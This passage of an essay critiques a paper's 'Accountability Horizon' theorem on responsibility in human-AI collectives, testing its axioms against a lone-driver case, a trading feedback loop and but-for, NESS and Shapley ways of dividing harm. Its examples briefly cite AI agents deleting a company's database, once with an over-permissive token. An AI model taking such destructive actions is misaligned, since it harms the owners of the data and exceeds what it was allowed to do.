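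The paper also argues that more transparency or auditing cannot solve the problem as long as the agents' autonomy stays the same. This is true largely by definition. If a better display lets a supervisor see what an agent believes, the paper counts that as a reduction in the agent's epistemic autonomy.

### A lone driver

The axioms conflict even in a case with no feedback loop and no AI. Suppose someone drives home alone with a 0.1 per cent chance of crashing, and crashes. The foreseeability axiom limits the driver to at most 0.1 per cent of the responsibility, but completeness requires the driver to bear all of it, because nobody else contributed. No division satisfies both, so by the paper's standard nobody can legitimately answer for the crash. Even a drunk driver with a 5 per cent chance of crashing could bear at most 5 per cent of the responsibility under foreseeability.

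This contradicts the paper's claim that collectives without mixed loops are governable at any level of autonomy, since adding an AI system that only chooses the music would change nothing. It also undermines the claim that a legitimate division of responsibility always exists below the horizon. If the driver shares the steering with an assistant that almost never acts independently, Λ is close to zero, far below the horizon. But if each of them could give the crash a probability of only 0.001, they can bear no more than 0.002 of the responsibility between them. The paper's proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1.

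The trouble is that the axiom defines foreseeability by how strongly the driver expected a crash. Any driver knows that a crash can happen and how to make one less likely, and that is normally enough to make it foreseeable. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite a principle from the law of damages, that liability should be proportional to the probability that the defendant's action caused the harm. But that probability is different from how likely the driver thought a crash was. Once the lone driver has crashed, the driving almost certainly caused the crash, however unlikely a crash was beforehand.

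The axiom also makes responsibility depend on how finely one describes the outcome, even when the driver does the same thing. If the 0.1 per cent chance is spread evenly over ten junctions, the driver can bear at most 0.001 responsibility for "a crash" but at most 0.0001 for "a crash at the fourth junction".

Completeness is doubtful as well, because shares of blame don't have to add up to 1. If two people together push a third under a train, each can deserve full blame. Courts can likewise hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, a rule Tibebu and Shemtaga mention as a precedent for sharing accountability among groups. The rule lets the victim recover the full amount without the court first dividing liability into fractions.

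### Probabilities that do not add up

The bound of 1 − Λ has a separate problem, even if one accepts all four axioms. Suppose the trading firm sorts its days into two types, days with a serious loss and days without one, and only the members of the loop affect which type occurs. The probabilities a member gives to the two types must add up to 1. But if Λ is 0.7, the bound allows at most 0.3 for each, or 0.6 in total.

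Tibebu and Shemtaga claim the bound only for outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect. That doesn't help, because if no outsider can change the probability of a loss, no outsider can change the probability of avoiding one. The bound has to hold for both types, which requires

2 × (1 − Λ) ≥ 1,

so Λ can be at most one half. The Accountability Horizon is 0.5 for a loop of two members and higher for every larger loop. With two types of outcome, the bound therefore fails in every case in which the theorem is supposed to apply.

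The proof wrongly infers a limit on probability from a limit on information. If serious losses occur on one day in a hundred, someone who knows nothing about the trading agents can still assign a 99 per cent probability to a day without serious losses. A formula in the paper's appendix starts from how common the outcome is, but the theorem's bound leaves this out.

Even if the bound were correct, the threshold would, strangely, permit more autonomy as the smallest loop gets larger, because more members share the responsibility. At a Λ of 0.7, a loop of three is above its threshold of 0.667, but a loop of four is below its threshold of 0.75. The firm could restore accountability on paper by routing every message through one more employee, which is close to the opposite of what writers on the problem of many hands would recommend.

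Tibebu and Shemtaga report that simulations of 3,000 random collectives matched the theorem perfectly. This was almost inevitable, because for each collective with a mixed loop, the program calculated Λ, the threshold and the unassigned share using the paper's formulas, and the formula for the unassigned share becomes positive exactly at the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the simulations check only internal consistency and do not show that the model fits real systems. The simulations also didn't test the bound, which is where the inconsistency lies.

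### What a feedback loop does to foresight

The theorem fails, but the concern behind it is reasonable, because feedback does make outcomes harder to foresee. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research on mixed teams, describes how one agent's output becomes another's input, so that errors can grow and become difficult to detect or attribute.

A simple loop shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a trader and two trading agents react to each other in a circle, each passing on 90 per cent of any change it receives. If the trader sells one extra unit, the change comes back as 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729 units, which the trader also sells. Each further round is smaller, and the trader's total extra sales approach 1/(1 − 0.729), or about 3.7 units.

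If the trader has slightly misjudged the group and each member really passes on 95 per cent, the change comes back as 0.857 units and the total rises to about 7.0.

| | Each passes on 90% | Each passes on 95% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change goes round once and stops | 0.73 units | 0.86 units | 18% |
| The change keeps circulating | 3.7 units | 7.0 units | 90% |

When the loop is closed, the same small misjudgement leads to an error five times as large. If each member passed on 100 per cent or more, the selling would never settle. Tibebu and Shemtaga exclude such loops from their theorem, though a trading firm should fear them most.

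This makes it harder for a person to meet the knowledge condition for individual control, but foresight has no sharp limit. A trader who has seen such a loop before may foresee it quite well, while one who doesn't know that it exists may be helpless even if the agents are simple. One of the paper's practical suggestions still holds although its proof fails. It recommends that AI agents not observe and adapt to a human reviewer's responses while the same decision is under way. In the example, that would confine the change to the top row of the table.

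### Dividing a harm among several causes

Even when everyone knows exactly what happened, there are several ways to say who caused it. Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test. An action is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, with everything else unchanged.

This test works well when each of several failures was necessary for the harm. Suppose a company loses its data only because four safeguards failed at once, much as in the deletion of PocketOS's database. If any one of the four had worked, the data would have survived, so all four failures count as causes under the test, as do both of the factories that killed the fish.

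The but-for test gives the wrong answer when either of two failures would have been enough on its own. If the clemency board and the governor both refuse clemency, agreement from only one of them would not have saved the prisoner. So neither refusal counts as a cause under the test, even though the prisoner died because of them.

Legal scholars have a broader test for such cases, known as NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, an action is a cause if it was needed to complete some set of conditions that was enough to bring about the harm. The board's refusal was enough by itself, and so was the governor's, so both count as causes. But the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

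Shapley shares give each failure a numerical share of a harm. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint undertaking, and Tibebu and Shemtaga mention it as one possible basis for sharing accountability within groups. To apply it to a harm, one imagines the failures happening one after another, in every possible order. A failure's share is the fraction of those orders in which it turns the situation from safe to harmful.

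Four failures can occur in 24 orders. If all four are necessary for the harm, it occurs only with the last one. Each failure is last in 6 of the 24 orders, so each gets a quarter of the responsibility. If there are two failures and either is sufficient, the harm occurs with the first. Each is first in one of the two orders, so each gets half, even though neither passes the but-for test.

The method also handles mixtures. Suppose an access token grants too many permissions, and two agents independently use it to send the same command to delete a database. The deletion required the token and at least one of the agents. These three failures can be ordered in six ways. The token is decisive in the four orders where it comes second or third, because at least one agent has already failed by then. In the other two, the token comes first and the next agent is decisive.

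| What went wrong | But-for causes | NESS causes | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four failures, all necessary | All four | All four | A quarter each |
| Two failures, each sufficient | Neither | Both | A half each |
| A token and two agents, either of which was enough | The token | All three | Token two thirds, each agent one sixth |

These shares always add up to 1, as the completeness axiom requires, and they don't depend on how likely anyone thought the harm was. The lone driver gets a share of 1. So there is no general obstacle to dividing a harm completely among its causes, with or without AI.

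But a share in causing something doesn't measure blame, because the calculation treats a reckless decision and an undetectable fault alike and assigns shares to software as well as people. The shares also depend on what counts as a separate member. Suppose one company was behind three of the four necessary failures and another was behind the fourth. If each failure counts as a member, the companies' shares are three quarters and one quarter. If each company counts as one member instead, the same facts give each a half, because both were necessary.

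Shapley shares are also a poor guide to who could have prevented the harm. When four failures were all necessary, each has a share of a quarter, even though correcting any one of them would have prevented all of the harm. Two failures that were each sufficient have larger shares, a half each, even though correcting just one would have prevented nothing.
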